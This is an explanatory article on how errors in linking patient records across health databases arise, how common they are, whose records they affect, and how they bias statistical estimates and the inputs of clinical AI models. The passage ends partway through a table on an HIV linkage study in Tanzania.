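# How errors in health data linkage propagate into clinical AI behaviour

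## How are a patient's records joined, and what can go wrong?

Record linkage means deciding which records, in one database or several, belong to the same person. Hospitals, laboratories, pharmacies and death registers keep separate files, usually with their own patient numbers, so software has to join those files before anyone can see a patient's whole history. Much of that history is then stored in an electronic health record (EHR), the software and database that hold a patient's chart. The statistical theory of linkage dates from the late 1950s and 1960s, and researchers still use it for tasks such as connecting hospital stays with later deaths.

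Clinical AI systems now use the joined records too. Some are prediction models, which estimate a risk from a chart, such as the chance that a patient's kidneys will fail this week. Others are language models that summarise a chart or answer a doctor's questions about it. Both kinds work only from the record, so they treat wrongly joined data as the patient's own. If another patient's blood test has been added to the chart, a prediction model computes a risk from it as usual, and the result looks no different on the screen.

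### One blood result on its way to a model

A creatinine test, for example, shows how well the kidneys are clearing waste. A nurse draws the blood and labels the tube with the patient's name, birth date and hospital number. The analyser measures 180 micromoles per litre, and the laboratory's computer stores that value under the identity on the label. An interface, a program that passes messages between two systems, then sends the value to the hospital's EHR with a test code, a unit, a time and the patient's identifiers. AHIMA's *Managing the Integrity of Patient Identity in Health Information Exchange* (2009), a practice guide from the American association of health records managers, gives the usual number of interfaces in a single hospital as 30 to 50, many of which check a message against details such as the patient's name and birth date.

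When the message arrives, it must be matched to a patient in the patient index, the register that assigns each person an identifier and lists the records filed under it. If the message fits an entry, the EHR files the result in that person's chart. If it fits none, the software may open a new chart or hold the message for a clerk. ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), a safety guide from the US government's health IT office, advises hospitals to check the index before importing any data, to write down how they will identify patients in data from outside laboratories, and to work through the queue of matching errors every day.

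The model is the last step. A model that estimates the risk of kidney failure might take two inputs from this test: the latest creatinine, and its rise above the patient's lowest value of the past year. The rise is meaningful only if both values came from the same person.

Any of these steps can go wrong, including the first. If the nurse's label identifies the wrong patient (an error laboratories call "wrong blood in tube"), the index files the result in that patient's record, and better matching cannot prevent this.

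### Exact rules

Joining records is easy in Scandinavia, where each resident has one number for health care, tax, schooling and the courts. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) describes the linkage error there as marginal. Elsewhere, a patient's number is often missing, mistyped or valid in only one institution. Software then has to compare names, birth dates, sex and addresses, which can be the same for different people, change over time or be recorded incorrectly.

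The simpler method, deterministic linkage, applies fixed rules. *Approach to record linkage of primary care data* (Padmanabhan, Carty and colleagues, 2018) describes the eight rules that England's health service applied in order for years. The first required an exact match on NHS number (the national patient number), sex, birth date and postcode. Later steps dropped or loosened these conditions, and the eighth required only a match on NHS number. About 96% of the matches between general practice and hospital records came from the first two steps.

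NHS England has since replaced the eight steps with a service that searches a master list of 80 million patient records. Chan, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care*, describe the change for one large research database, which first used the new links in its November 2024 release. The new method still follows a set of rules, which NHS Digital describes in *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm*. A hospital record that agrees with the list on NHS number and full birth date counts as a certain match, and more than 99% of hospital records match this way. Hospital records arrive without names, so for most of the rest the software looks for people with the same birth date, sex and postcode. It links the record if it finds exactly one person, but if it finds two, as it always will for twin sisters who live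 together, it rejects both.

Exact rules miss many true pairs because a typing slip, a new surname or a blank field breaks the agreement. They seldom join different people's records, which rarely agree on every item. The share of true pairs missed can be large when the records have no shared number. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, joined English babies' birth records to their mothers' delivery records. Exact agreement on six items, including the hospital, the mother's age and the baby's sex, linked 42% of the babies. Adding further items and a method that scores partial agreement raised the figure to 98%.

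### Match weights

That second method is probabilistic linkage. It asks of each field how much an agreement, or a disagreement, ought to count. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, explain it through two probabilities:

- m is the chance that a field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. Typing errors and house moves keep it below 1.
- u is the chance that a field agrees when the two records belong to different people. For sex it is about one half, for month of birth about one twelfth.

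A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The sum over all fields is the match weight, and because the logarithm is to base 2, every extra point doubles the strength of the evidence for a match. These formulas are in everyday use. For example, the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide*, the manual for the state's immunisation register, gives both.

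Suppose a laboratory message and an entry in the patient index agree on sex, birth date and surname but differ on postcode. The values of m and u below are illustrative.

| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | agrees | +0.99 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/30,000 | agrees | +14.83 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | agrees | +6.57 |
| Postcode | 0.85 | 0.001 | differs | −2.74 |
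| Total | | | | +19.65 |

The weights sum to a little over 19.6. Raising 2 to that power gives roughly 820,000, so this pattern is about 820,000 times as likely for two records of one person as for records of two strangers. But if the index lists a million people and only one of them is the patient, the odds that any given entry is the right one start at one in a million. Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence: 820,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.82. Odds of 0.82 to 1 mean a probability of about 45% that the entry is the patient's.

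Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. Among a million strangers, about 0.17 on average will share the patient's sex, birth date and surname but have a different postcode. The patient's own entry will show that pattern with a probability of about 0.14, mostly because people move house. The probability that the link is correct is therefore 0.14 / 0.31, or about 45%, so it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right even though three of the four fields agree, including the full date of birth.

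If the postcode had also agreed, the total weight would be 32.1 and the match probability above 99.9%. If the index had instead been the size of England's master list, 80 million records, the original weight of 19.6 would give a probability of about 1%. A match weight is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the index, and a cut-off that works in one hospital may not work in the regional network that the hospital joins.

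The example makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It uses a single u for every surname, although agreement on a rare name is much stronger evidence than agreement on Smith, and better systems adjust for that. It also adds up the weights, which assumes that fields agree or disagree independently of each other. That assumption fails within families. Same-sex twins who live together agree on all four fields and score 32.1, even though they are two people. Comparing given names separates most twins, but AHIMA's list of common pitfalls includes twins with the same first name, and ONC recommends a multiple-birth flag at registration so that nobody later merges their charts.

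### Five kinds of error

A *false match* joins the records of two different people as if they belonged to one person. AHIMA gives the example of two cousins, named after the same relative, who live near each other and have similar birth dates. If a regional exchange joins their records, one cousin's penicillin allergy appears in the other's history, and a doctor needlessly withholds the best drug.

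A *missed match* leaves one person's records unjoined. For example, a woman takes a new surname when she marries, but the clinic that diagnosed her irregular heartbeat still has her under the old one, so the emergency department finds no heart disease or blood thinner on her record.

A *duplicate record* is a second chart for the same patient in the same system, caused by a missed match inside one institution. Clerks create most duplicates at registration, and *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026) reports that they make up roughly 5% to 10% of hospital records. In the creatinine example, last year's normal value stays in the first chart and today's 180 goes into the second, so neither chart shows the rise.

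An *overlay* is a false match inside one institution, in which one patient's data is written into another patient's chart. AHIMA names three causes: registration staff select the wrong person from a list, an interface with weak matching writes into the wrong chart, or someone merges two charts that belong to different people. If a clerk picks the wrong John Smith, the kidney result of 180 goes to a healthy man, whose computed risk jumps, and the man with failing kidneys has no result.

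An *integration fault* is an error in moving or translating data between systems, and it can happen even when the records are matched to the right patient. Suppose a laboratory reports a creatinine of 180 micromoles per litre, which is about 2.0 milligrams per decilitre, the unit common in the United States. If the interface drops the unit and the EHR assumes milligrams per decilitre, the chart shows 180 milligrams per decilitre, about ninety times too high. Any range check would catch that value. If two rows are swapped in the table that translates one hospital's drug codes into another's, the error is harder to detect, because the chart then lists an ordinary drug that the patient never took.

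These errors also accumulate. England's national hospital dataset, for instance, is built by linking each patient's separate visits, and Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that mistakes in that step carry over when researchers link the dataset to general practice records.

### Counting the errors, and trading one for the other

To measure linkage errors, someone has to know the truth for at least a sample. Harron, Doidge and colleagues had it for 72,817 births, because computer systems in 15 English maternity units stored the mother's and the baby's NHS numbers on the same record. They ran their linkage without those numbers and compared. Every possible pair of records falls into one of four cells:

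| | Records of the same person (here, a mother and her own baby) | Records of different people (here, a baby and another mother) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | True match: 71,884 | False match: 636 |
| Not linked | Missed match: 933 | True non-match: all other pairs |

Sensitivity is the share of true pairs that the software found (71,884 out of 72,817, or 98.7%). Positive predictive value is the share of a test's positive results that are right, which here means the share of links that are correct (71,884 out of 72,520, or 99.1%). The mismatch rate, written λ, is the remaining 0.9% of links. Specificity, the share of different-person pairs that the software correctly left unlinked, is of little use in linkage because the bottom right cell holds billions of pairs, so almost any method would score close to 100%.

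Of the 933 missed matches, only 297 were babies with no link at all. The other 636 are also counted as false matches, because a baby linked to the wrong mother is missing the link to the right one. An overlay causes both errors in the same way, so counting false and missed matches as separate errors can mislead.

Probabilistic linkage accepts two records as a match when their weight reaches a threshold, and lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but increases false ones. *Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) gives an example in which a threshold of 15 keeps false matches below 1% of links but misses 40% of the true pairs. A threshold of −5 finds 90% of the true pairs, but 30% of its links are false. For every 1,000 true pairs, the strict setting produces 600 correct links and at most 6 false ones, while the loose setting produces 900 correct links and about 390 false ones.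 Moving from the strict setting to the loose one therefore adds more false links than correct ones.

No threshold avoids both errors, as the 45% example shows. A patient who has moved house and a stranger who shares her surname and birthday produce the same pattern and therefore the same weight. A cut-off above 19.6 rejects both, and a lower one accepts both. Only more information, such as a given name, phone number or previous address, can tell them apart. Many linkage teams therefore set two thresholds and send the pairs in between to a human reviewer. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital records, the researchers tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, reviewed by hand the kinds of link that each one added, and settled on 21.5. Whether a missed match or a false match is worse depends on what the links are for.

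Once a link passes the threshold, the joined record doesn't show whether its probability was 60% or 99.9% unless the software passes that probability along. *Probabilistic Linkage Pipeline Improving Linkage Quality and Explainability in Healthcare* (Laidler, Imaz Blanco and Balasubramanian, 2025) describes a probabilistic pipeline being built to replace NHS England's linkage rules. The pipeline passes the probability along, and in preliminary results its linkage quality was up to 19% better than the existing method's.

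### Where an error reaches the model

An error can reach a clinical AI system at three points, with different consequences at each.

Linkage errors can affect a model through its *training data*, the past records developers use to fit it. If the linkage fails to join a patient's hospital stay to her death certificate, the training set records her as a survivor, which slightly shifts the model's survival estimates for the patients it scores. What counts as a missing link can also change. When Chan and colleagues compared the old and new English methods, about 2.5 million patient records in one database, 7.0% of those present in both releases, went from eligible for linkage to hospital data to ineligible. The old definition required only a validly formatted NHS number, whereas the new one requires the software to have traced the person. Under the old definition, a developer could take the absence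 of a hospital record to mean that the patient had never been admitted, but for many of those 2.5 million it was unknown whether they had been.

Errors in the *test data*, the records that developers hold back to measure how well the model performs, distort its scores without changing the model. The same lost death certificate would make a model that correctly rated the woman as high risk appear to have raised a false alarm. A hospital might reject a good model or buy a poor one on such evidence. Developers usually split one linked dataset into training and test sets, so both sets often contain the same faults, and the test cannot reveal mistakes that the model learned from them.

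The third point is the *live input*, whatever the system reads about the patient in front of the doctor. Even if the model is excellent and was tested properly, it can compute John Smith's risk from another man's kidney results. The harm affects one or two people at a time, but it occurs within hours. Most linkage errors that affect language models reach them at this point. Many of these models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages from the patient's chart and the model writes its answer from them. The search step treats an overlaid discharge letter like any other passage in the chart.

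Research teams and hospitals usually join records with different software. Research teams link whole databases in batches, months after the events and typically across institutions, and their characteristic errors are false and missed matches. A hospital's own index has to assign each message to a patient as it arrives, and its characteristic errors are duplicates, overlays and integration faults. Corrections made in one system often don't reach the other. If records staff untangle John Smith's chart on Tuesday, the live model gets the right creatinine from then on, but an extract that the developers took on Monday keeps the wrong one until somebody rebuilds it.

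## How common are linkage errors, and whose records do they affect?

England's national hospital dataset uses fixed rules to link each patient's visits, and for years nobody had checked those rules against an outside source. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested them against a registry of children's intensive care, whose staff had already worked out which admissions belonged to the same child. The rules link two records that agree on sex, birth date and NHS number. Otherwise, they link records that agree on sex, birth date and postcode if either the hospital's own patient number also agrees or the two NHS numbers do not conflict.

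The team ran these rules over 166,406 admissions to 33 units between 2004 and early 2014. Of the 88,596 records that truly matched another record of the same child, the rules missed 3,609, or 4.1%. Of the other 77,810, the rules wrongly matched 176, or 0.2%. These errors lowered the apparent share of admissions that were readmissions from 53.2% to 51.2%, an undercount of 3.8%.

Small differences in how the team handled postcodes changed these rates a lot. When they required a strictly formatted postcode, missed matches rose to 7.3% and false matches stayed at 0.2%. When they only deleted the spaces from postcodes, missed matches fell to 3.8% but false matches rose to 3.4%. In counts, that is roughly 270 fewer missed matches and about 2,500 more false ones.

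The team expected the rules to perform worse in the hospital dataset itself, because registry staff check their data more carefully. They then tested the rules there in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, using 417,259 records of patients aged up to 23. The rules missed 8.6% of matches in records from 1998 to 2003, 1.3% from 2004 to 2009 and 0.4% from 2010 to 2015, so the expectation held only for the early years. Much of the improvement probably comes from more complete recording of the NHS number, which was missing from 48.7% of male patients' records in the first period and 1.1% in the last. This second test had no outside source of truth. The researchers built their reference from the same identifiers plus details such as diagnoses and the patient's general practice, so an error made by both methods would not show up.

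False matches look rare in Scotland too. *Record linked retrospective cohort study of 4.6 million people exploring ethnic variations* compared the health numbers its linkage picked for 630,121 records with the numbers hospitals had already entered on them. At most 503 (0.08%) of the numbers picked by the linkage were wrong.

These are measurements of particular methods on particular data. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* gives a figure of 99% accuracy for England's later linkage service, but this is a target.

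### Duplicates, and why the rates do not line up

American figures mostly concern duplicate records and are less reliable. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* cites a 2009 survey of healthcare organisations in Minneapolis and St Paul for the usual estimate of 5% to 10%. In *Matching identifiers in electronic health records* (2013), McCoy, Wright and colleagues counted records with matching identifiers at five academic medical centres. The number of records under each centre's most common name ranged from 41 to 2,552. This range doesn't measure differences in duplication, because a large centre may treat many different people with the same name. But the centres also differed widely in how they prevented, found and removed duplicates, so their true duplicate rates probably differ as well.

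Other studies found similar rates. *Duplicate Medical Records in the Inpatient Setting, Perceptions and Experiences* (DeMey, Keniston and colleagues) reports that up to 10% of inpatients at the University of Colorado Hospital had duplicate records. *Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data* (Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of duplicates in the patient index of South Africa's Western Cape province fell from about 16.8% in December 2015 to 9.6% in October 2020.

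These numbers are a poor basis for ranking hospitals or countries, because they depend on the denominator, on which patients are counted and on when. The 3,609 missed matches in the children's registry are 4.1% of the true matches but only 2.2% of all the records. A survey of inpatients will tend to find more duplicates than a survey of everyone in the index, because inpatients usually have more visits and each visit is another chance for a clerk to open a second chart. A count taken just after a clean-up will also be lower than one taken before it.

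A record can also go unlinked because it has no match. The Scottish researchers could not match 6% of 4.9 million census records to the health register, and some of those people may never have registered with a doctor.

Overlays are harder to count than duplicates. A clerk can find duplicates by searching the index for entries that look alike, but an overlay leaves only one entry, so there is nothing to compare it with.

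### Whose records go wrong

The largest American comparison, *Epidemiology of Patient Record Duplication* (2025), covers 3,018,413 patients at one urban academic centre. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a duplicate record between groups. A ratio of 1.35 for Black patients means that if 10% of White patients had a duplicate, about 13% of Black patients would. The table lists these ratios alongside those Hagger-Johnson and colleagues calculated for missed and false matches in the children's registry.

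| | Duplicate record (US centre) | Missed match (children's registry) | False match (children's registry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | 1.35 | 3.59 | 4.12 |
| Asian, compared with White | not reported | 1.35 | 3.16 |
| Hispanic, compared with non-Hispanic | 1.48 | not reported | not reported |
| Male, compared with female | 0.88 | 0.98 (no clear difference) | 1.77 |
| Older age | 1.01 | 0.93 per year | 0.95 per year |
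| More long-term illness (Charlson index, a score for serious conditions) | 1.10 | not reported | not reported |
| More encounters with the health system | 1.01 | not reported | not reported |
| Postcode or area deprivation missing | not reported | 3.10 | 1.25 (no clear difference) |

If the odds ratio of 1.01 applies to each extra encounter, a patient with fifty more encounters has about 1.6 times the odds of a duplicate. The association between age and errors is reversed between the two datasets, and both patterns are plausible. Older Americans have had decades to acquire a second chart, while a newborn in Britain may reach intensive care before anyone has entered a full set of identifiers.

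The ratios for false matches are imprecise because only 82 patients in that model had a false match. For Black children, the confidence interval runs from 1.81 to 9.38. The ethnic gap in missed matches was much smaller in the hospital dataset. From 1998 to 2003, the rules missed 7.0% of matches for Black patients and 6.8% for White patients. From 2010 to 2015, they missed 0.4% for Black patients, 0.3% for White patients, 0.6% for Asian patients and 0.9% for the group labelled Chinese or Other.

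The big gaps in the hospital data affect homeless patients and those with an address outside England. In 2010 to 2015, the rules still missed 31.6% of matches for patients with an address outside England (including Wales and Scotland), compared with 0.4% overall. More than half of these patients' records had no NHS number. The rules assigned 1,031 identities to patients with no fixed abode, compared with 782 people in the reference. That is an excess of about 32%, against 3% for all patients, though some of it may come from how the researchers classified people whose address changed between visits. Deprivation made little difference, as missed-match rates in the poorest fifth of areas were within 0.3 percentage points of the rest in every period.

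Unequal linkage is common but not universal. *Data Linkage*, a systematic review, found fourteen studies that compared ethnic or racial groups. Minority patients had lower linkage rates in seven of them, and five found no difference. Evidence of variation by place was more consistent, with 13 of 14 studies finding that linkage quality differed between hospitals or regions. Later work also found lower linkage rates in minority groups. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage* reports that White mental health patients in South London were more likely to match to hospital data than patients from any other recorded ethnic group. In the Scottish census, 94.0% of all records matched, compared with 83.1% of those in the "Other" ethnic group.

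Some apparent differences between groups of people are differences between the systems that hold their data. In the 2026 evaluation, Indiana researchers checked their matching software against 62,000 pairs of records that human reviewers had classified. The software did worse on newborn screening records than on records from the statewide hospital exchange, and this held for White, Black and Asian babies. Within the newborn data, accuracy was fairly similar across races. The evaluation may understate the gaps, though, because its comparison by race included only pairs in which both records gave the same race, which excluded the patients with the patchiest records. Ethnicity was missing from 84% of the exchange's records.

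### Names, addresses and busy front desks

Names cause many of the errors when software matches records by name. *Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, a case study of that country's national patient index, breaks down the identity errors that led to duplicate records at one large healthcare provider in 2018. Use of a married name in one place and a family name in another accounted for 29%, spelling mistakes for another 29%, and conflicting local patient numbers for 20%. Switching between married and family names would mostly affect women, which fits the lower odds of a duplicate among American men.

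Names cannot explain the English results in the same way, because the English linkage rules don't use them. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues suggest that front-line staff may be unfamiliar with the naming conventions of some ethnic groups. If so, the effect on linkage is probably indirect. A clerk who enters the family name as the given name can't find the patient on the national list, so the record goes forward without an NHS number, and the rules then have too little information to link it.

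Missing NHS numbers were the main problem in the hospital dataset. When the researchers added a probabilistic step, the most common new link, with 3,642 cases, joined records that had the same sex, birth date and postcode but different hospital numbers and no NHS number to compare. In another 1,809 cases, the NHS number and postcode were both missing but the hospital number matched. Babies were especially exposed because a fault in the national system had left the postcode off most birth records until 2014. House moves and mistyped addresses were a smaller cause, with 722 cases in which the hospital number matched but the postcode did not.

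A registrar can cause an overlay even when a search returns only one patient. *Overlaid medical records more dangerous than duplicates*, a trade-press article, describes a registrar who finds only one Tabitha Jorgenson in the system and selects her record, although the woman at the desk is a new patient with the same name.

In the children's registry, unplanned admissions had about the same odds of a missed match as planned ones (odds ratio 1.03). But dedicated audit staff enter the registry's data separately from the hospital's main systems, so it is a poor source for judging how rushed registration affects linkage. Emergencies ought to make linkage errors more common, since staff have less time to check identifiers and emergency departments leave more fields blank.

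### Do duplicate charts kill patients?

In February 2026 Gavriel Roda and colleagues published a study in *BMJ Quality & Safety* that made duplicate charts look deadly. They started with 73,275 eligible adults who had stayed in one of 12 hospitals in a large American health system between July 2022 and June 2023. They then compared 1,698 patients with duplicate charts against 4,388 similar patients without. (The 1,698 are 2.3% of those eligible. That is a minimum for the duplicate rate, because matching can discard patients who have no good counterpart.) BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, gives these results:

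| | Duplicate charts | Single chart |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 11% | 2.5% |
| Needed intensive care | 46% | 19% |
| Needed an emergency intervention | 6% | 5% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 12% | 11% |
| Average stay | 101 hours | 74 hours |

After further adjustment the odds of death were 4.7 times as high with duplicate charts, and the odds of intensive care 3.5 times.

Duplicate records plausibly do some harm. A doctor who opens the wrong chart may not see an allergy, and a team that has to search two charts works more slowly. Fifteen staff who had cared for patients with duplicates told DeMey and colleagues that the on-screen warning about a second chart was easy to miss.

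But if duplicate charts caused the whole difference in death rates, they would account for more than three in four of the deaths in this group. About 187 of the 1,698 patients died, and about 42 would have died at the other group's rate. Missing allergy information and slow searches seem unlikely to cause that many deaths.

An alternative explanation is that severe illness leads to duplicate records. For example, a man arrives unconscious and without a wallet, so the clerk opens a temporary chart. When his family later gives his name, he ends up with two charts. He is also far more likely to die than the average inpatient, whether or not he has a duplicate chart.

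Roda and colleagues tried to account for such differences with propensity score matching, which uses patients' recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each was to have a duplicate, then compares patients with similar estimates. Matching can largely remove the effect of characteristics included in the score, but not of those left out, unless they happen to correlate with something included. The researchers acknowledge that they could not account for the number of diagnoses or past encounters, both of which the three-million-patient study found to be associated with duplicates. Their later adjustment covered things like where patients went on discharge and how much support they needed there. These are known only at the end of a stay, so they are weak indicators of how ill a patient was on arrival.

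Patients with duplicate charts died 4.4 times as often as the others. A single hidden trait could explain that whole gap only if it were at least 4.4 times as common among patients with duplicates. The need for intensive care is only 2.4 times as common. Even if every death in both groups had followed intensive care, that difference would raise the death rate from 2.5% to about 6%, and the observed rate is 11%. Long-term illness is also too weakly associated with duplicates, since five extra points on the Charlson index go with only about 1.6 times the odds of having one. Being too ill to give one's name could be strongly enough associated to explain the gap, because it is itself a reason for creating a second chart.

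Two further details favour illness as the main explanation. If missing information had made stable patients deteriorate on the ward, one would expect many more emergency interventions, but the rates were 6% and 5%. A large gap in intensive care with hardly any gap in emergencies fits better with patients who were already very ill when they arrived. Hospitals may also leave duplicates in place longest for the sickest patients, because they have many active orders. At the University of Colorado Hospital, merging two charts during a stay can delete active orders, which staff must then re-enter by hand. Some of the staff whom DeMey and colleagues interviewed thought that losing orders was more dangerous than keeping two charts.

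The most useful next study would separate duplicates that existed before the admission from those that staff created during it. A second chart that a clinic opened three years earlier can't be a result of the emergency that led to the admission. If patients with old duplicates still died much more often than others with as many past visits and diagnoses, the evidence that duplicates cause harm would be far stronger. Roda and colleagues write that "a causal relationship has not been proved", as HealthDay (2026) quotes them. Most likely, illness accounts for most of the gap and the duplicate charts for some smaller, unknown part.

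In these hospitals, patients with a second chart died at more than four times the rate of the others. Whether or not the second charts contributed to those deaths, a prediction model that uses only one chart may be missing part of the history of the patients who most need to be flagged.

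## How does a linkage error become a biased estimate?

An overlay puts one wrong creatinine into one man's chart. An estimate, such as how much a high creatinine raises the risk of death, draws on thousands of charts, and the errors in them generally don't cancel out. Random false matches weaken the estimated relation between a cause and its effect, and missed matches often hide outcomes.

A hypothetical study uses two files. A hospital file shows which patients have kidney disease (the exposure), and a follow-up file shows whether each patient died within a year (the outcome). Half the patients have kidney disease. Of these, 10% die within the year, compared with 2% of the rest, so the true risk ratio, the risk with kidney disease divided by the risk without it, is 5.

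### False matches flatten the slope

Suppose that a share λ of the linked records, the mismatch rate, carries the outcome of some other person picked at random. Among patients with exposure x, a share 1 − λ contribute their own outcomes, which average E[y|x], the mean outcome for people with that x. The rest contribute a stranger's outcome. It has nothing to do with x, so it averages E[y], the mean over everybody. The analyst therefore sees:

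observed mean at x = (1 − λ) E[y|x] + λ E[y]

If the true relation is a straight line with slope β, the last term is the same at every x, so it shifts the line up or down without adding to its slope, which shrinks to (1 − λ)β. *FlexRL* (2026), which describes a software package for linking records, explains the same effect by separating the correct links from the false ones. Random false links have a slope of zero, so including them pulls the estimated slope toward zero.

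In the example, the overall risk of death is 6%. With λ = 10%, the apparent risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 6% = 9.6% in patients with kidney disease and 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 6% = 2.4% in the others, so the risk ratio falls from 5 to 4.

The difference between the groups shrinks by a factor of λ, from 8 percentage points to 7.2. The ratio also falls, from 5, because the strangers' deaths add proportionally more to a risk of 2% than to a risk of 10%. How far it falls depends on how common the exposure is. If 5% of patients had kidney disease, the ratio would fall to 4.5, and if 90% had it, to 3.6. The difference would be 7.2 points in both cases.

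False links also make a study look larger than it is, as *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* points out. When λ = 10%, only 9,000 of 10,000 linked records match a person's exposure to their own outcome, but the software computes the confidence interval from all 10,000. The interval is therefore too narrow, and the estimate itself is too small.

### Missed matches hide deaths

If the follow-up file is a death register, it lists only people who died. The analyst learns of a death through the link, so a patient whose death certificate fails to link counts as a survivor.

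If the software finds 80% of the deaths in both groups, the measured risks are 8% and 1.6% instead of 10% and 2%. Both are a fifth too low, but their ratio is still 5. A researcher can correctly conclude that kidney disease is dangerous, but a model trained on these data to predict a patient's actual risk will underestimate it.

The ratio changes when the software finds a larger share of the deaths in one group than in the other. If it finds 70% of the deaths among patients with kidney disease and 90% among the rest, the ratio falls to about 3.9. If the percentages are reversed, it rises to 6.4.

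| Error | Risk with kidney disease | Risk without | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 5.0 |
| 10% of links false, at random | 9.6% | 2.4% | 4.0 |
| 20% of deaths missed in both groups | 8% | 1.6% | 5.0 |
| 30% of deaths missed with kidney disease, 10% without | 7% | 1.8% | 3.9 |
| 10% of deaths missed with kidney disease, 30% without | 9% | 1.4% | 6.4 |

Linkage may well miss a larger share of deaths in one exposure group than in another. Missed matches are far more common among homeless patients and those with foreign addresses, for instance, so if an exposure is more common in those groups, linkage will miss a larger share of deaths among exposed patients.

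### What a missing link means

Those figures hold only because the analyst reads a missing link as "alive". In another study the same failure might mean an empty field, or a person who drops out of the analysis. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, therefore start from the design of the linkage. They ask whether the analyst reads the link itself as a fact about the patient, whether linkage decides who enters the study, and whether it can change how many people there seem to be. From the answers they derive eleven "linkage structures". Four of them cover most of the ground:

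| Study | Effect of a missed link | Effect of a false link |
|---|---|---|
| A patient list linked to a death register | A dead patient counts as alive (misclassification) | A survivor may count as dead (misclassification) |
| Birthweights added to a study from birth registrations | The birthweight is missing (missing data) | The study may hold another baby's birthweight (measurement error) |
| Airline passenger lists linked to hospital records, keeping only people found in both | The passenger drops out (selection) | A passenger with no hospital record may enter the study |
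| Patient lists of two similar services pooled into one | One person becomes two (splitting) | Two people become one (merging) |

Whether records need linking depends on the question as much as on the data. A file of hospital admissions needs no linkage if the analyst is counting admissions. If she is counting people, or first admissions, every missed match counts the same person again. Within one hospital, a duplicate splits one patient's records, and an overlay merges the records of different patients. The English linkage rules caused children's readmissions to be undercounted because they split records belonging to the same child.

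Doidge and Harron add that an error matters only if it changes the information. If the software links a dead patient to another dead person's certificate, the record still correctly shows that the patient died, though the date of death is probably wrong. They also observe that missed and false links to a register have opposite effects and can offset each other. This applies to totals, but comparisons between groups can still be wrong.

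Suppose the study has 10,000 patients with kidney disease, of whom 1,000 die, and 10,000 without, of whom 200 die. The software links one survivor in 200 to somebody else's death certificate. This adds 45 deaths to the kidney disease group and 49 to the other, so the ratio of their death rates drops from 5 to 4.2. Now suppose the software also misses 94 real deaths, spread evenly over everyone who died. The total returns to 1,200, so checking it against national statistics would not reveal the errors, but the ratio is about 4.1. Rare outcomes are especially vulnerable to false links, because even a small share of the survivors can be close to or exceed the number of real deaths.

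### False matches can also create an effect

Harron and colleagues write that false matches typically, but not always, bias an effect towards zero. The exceptions depend on which variables come from the second file. Slawski (2025) examines this for treatment effects in *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error*. If only the outcome comes from the second file and the errors are random, the average effect shrinks by the factor 1 − λ, as above. If the second file supplies the treatment, or the background traits used to make the groups comparable, further terms appear that can raise or lower the estimate.

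Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and 20% of the severe group die, compared with 4% of the mild group. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. An analyst who ignores severity will find that 16.8% of treated patients died, compared with 7.2% of untreated patients. The difference disappears if she compares patients of the same severity.

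Suppose severity now comes from a linked file with λ = 10%. Of the patients listed as severe, 5% are really mild, and 5% of those listed as mild are really severe. Among the patients listed as severe, 19.8% of the treated die and 17.2% of the untreated, because the misclassified mild cases are mostly untreated. Among those listed as mild, 6.8% of the treated die and 4.2% of the untreated. Averaged over both groups, a harmless drug appears to raise the risk of death by about 24%. The false matches weaken the adjustment for severity, so part of the original distortion returns.

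Uneven linkage errors can also make hospitals look more different than they are. In simulations of bloodstream infection rates in two children's intensive care units, *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* found that random errors, which affected both units equally, had no significant effect on the difference between them. When the errors were concentrated in one hospital, its infection rate looked lower than it was and the gap between the units grew. The bias in that gap reached 38% to 53%, depending on the match rate. Hospital rankings based on linked outcomes therefore partly reflect how accurately each hospital registers its patients.

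### Why studies disagree about how much it matters

Monchka, Gedara and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research*, found 13 published studies that measured how linkage errors affected results. Eleven reported a considerable impact, five on hazard ratios (how many times faster one group reaches an event than another), two on odds ratios, and four on rates or ratios. False matches reduced the estimated effects, and missed matches made estimates less precise and excluded some groups more than others.

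Eleven out of thirteen probably overstates how often linkage error biases an ordinary linked study, because researchers tend to test for linkage error where they suspect it, and findings of no difference are harder to publish. The review is useful mainly because the directions of bias it reports agree with the algebra.

An extreme case comes from rural Tanzania, where Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018) asked whether people who learn at a clinic that they have HIV register for care sooner than people who learn it in a village survey. In their study, *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses*, fieldworkers had established the true links in person by searching a population register and asking the patient to help settle doubtful cases. The researchers then used software alone to link the same 405 people by name, birth date and village at four thresholds.

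| Linkage | People in the analysis | Correct links | Hazard ratio, clinic against survey (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 405 | reference | 4.98 (3.34–7.42) |
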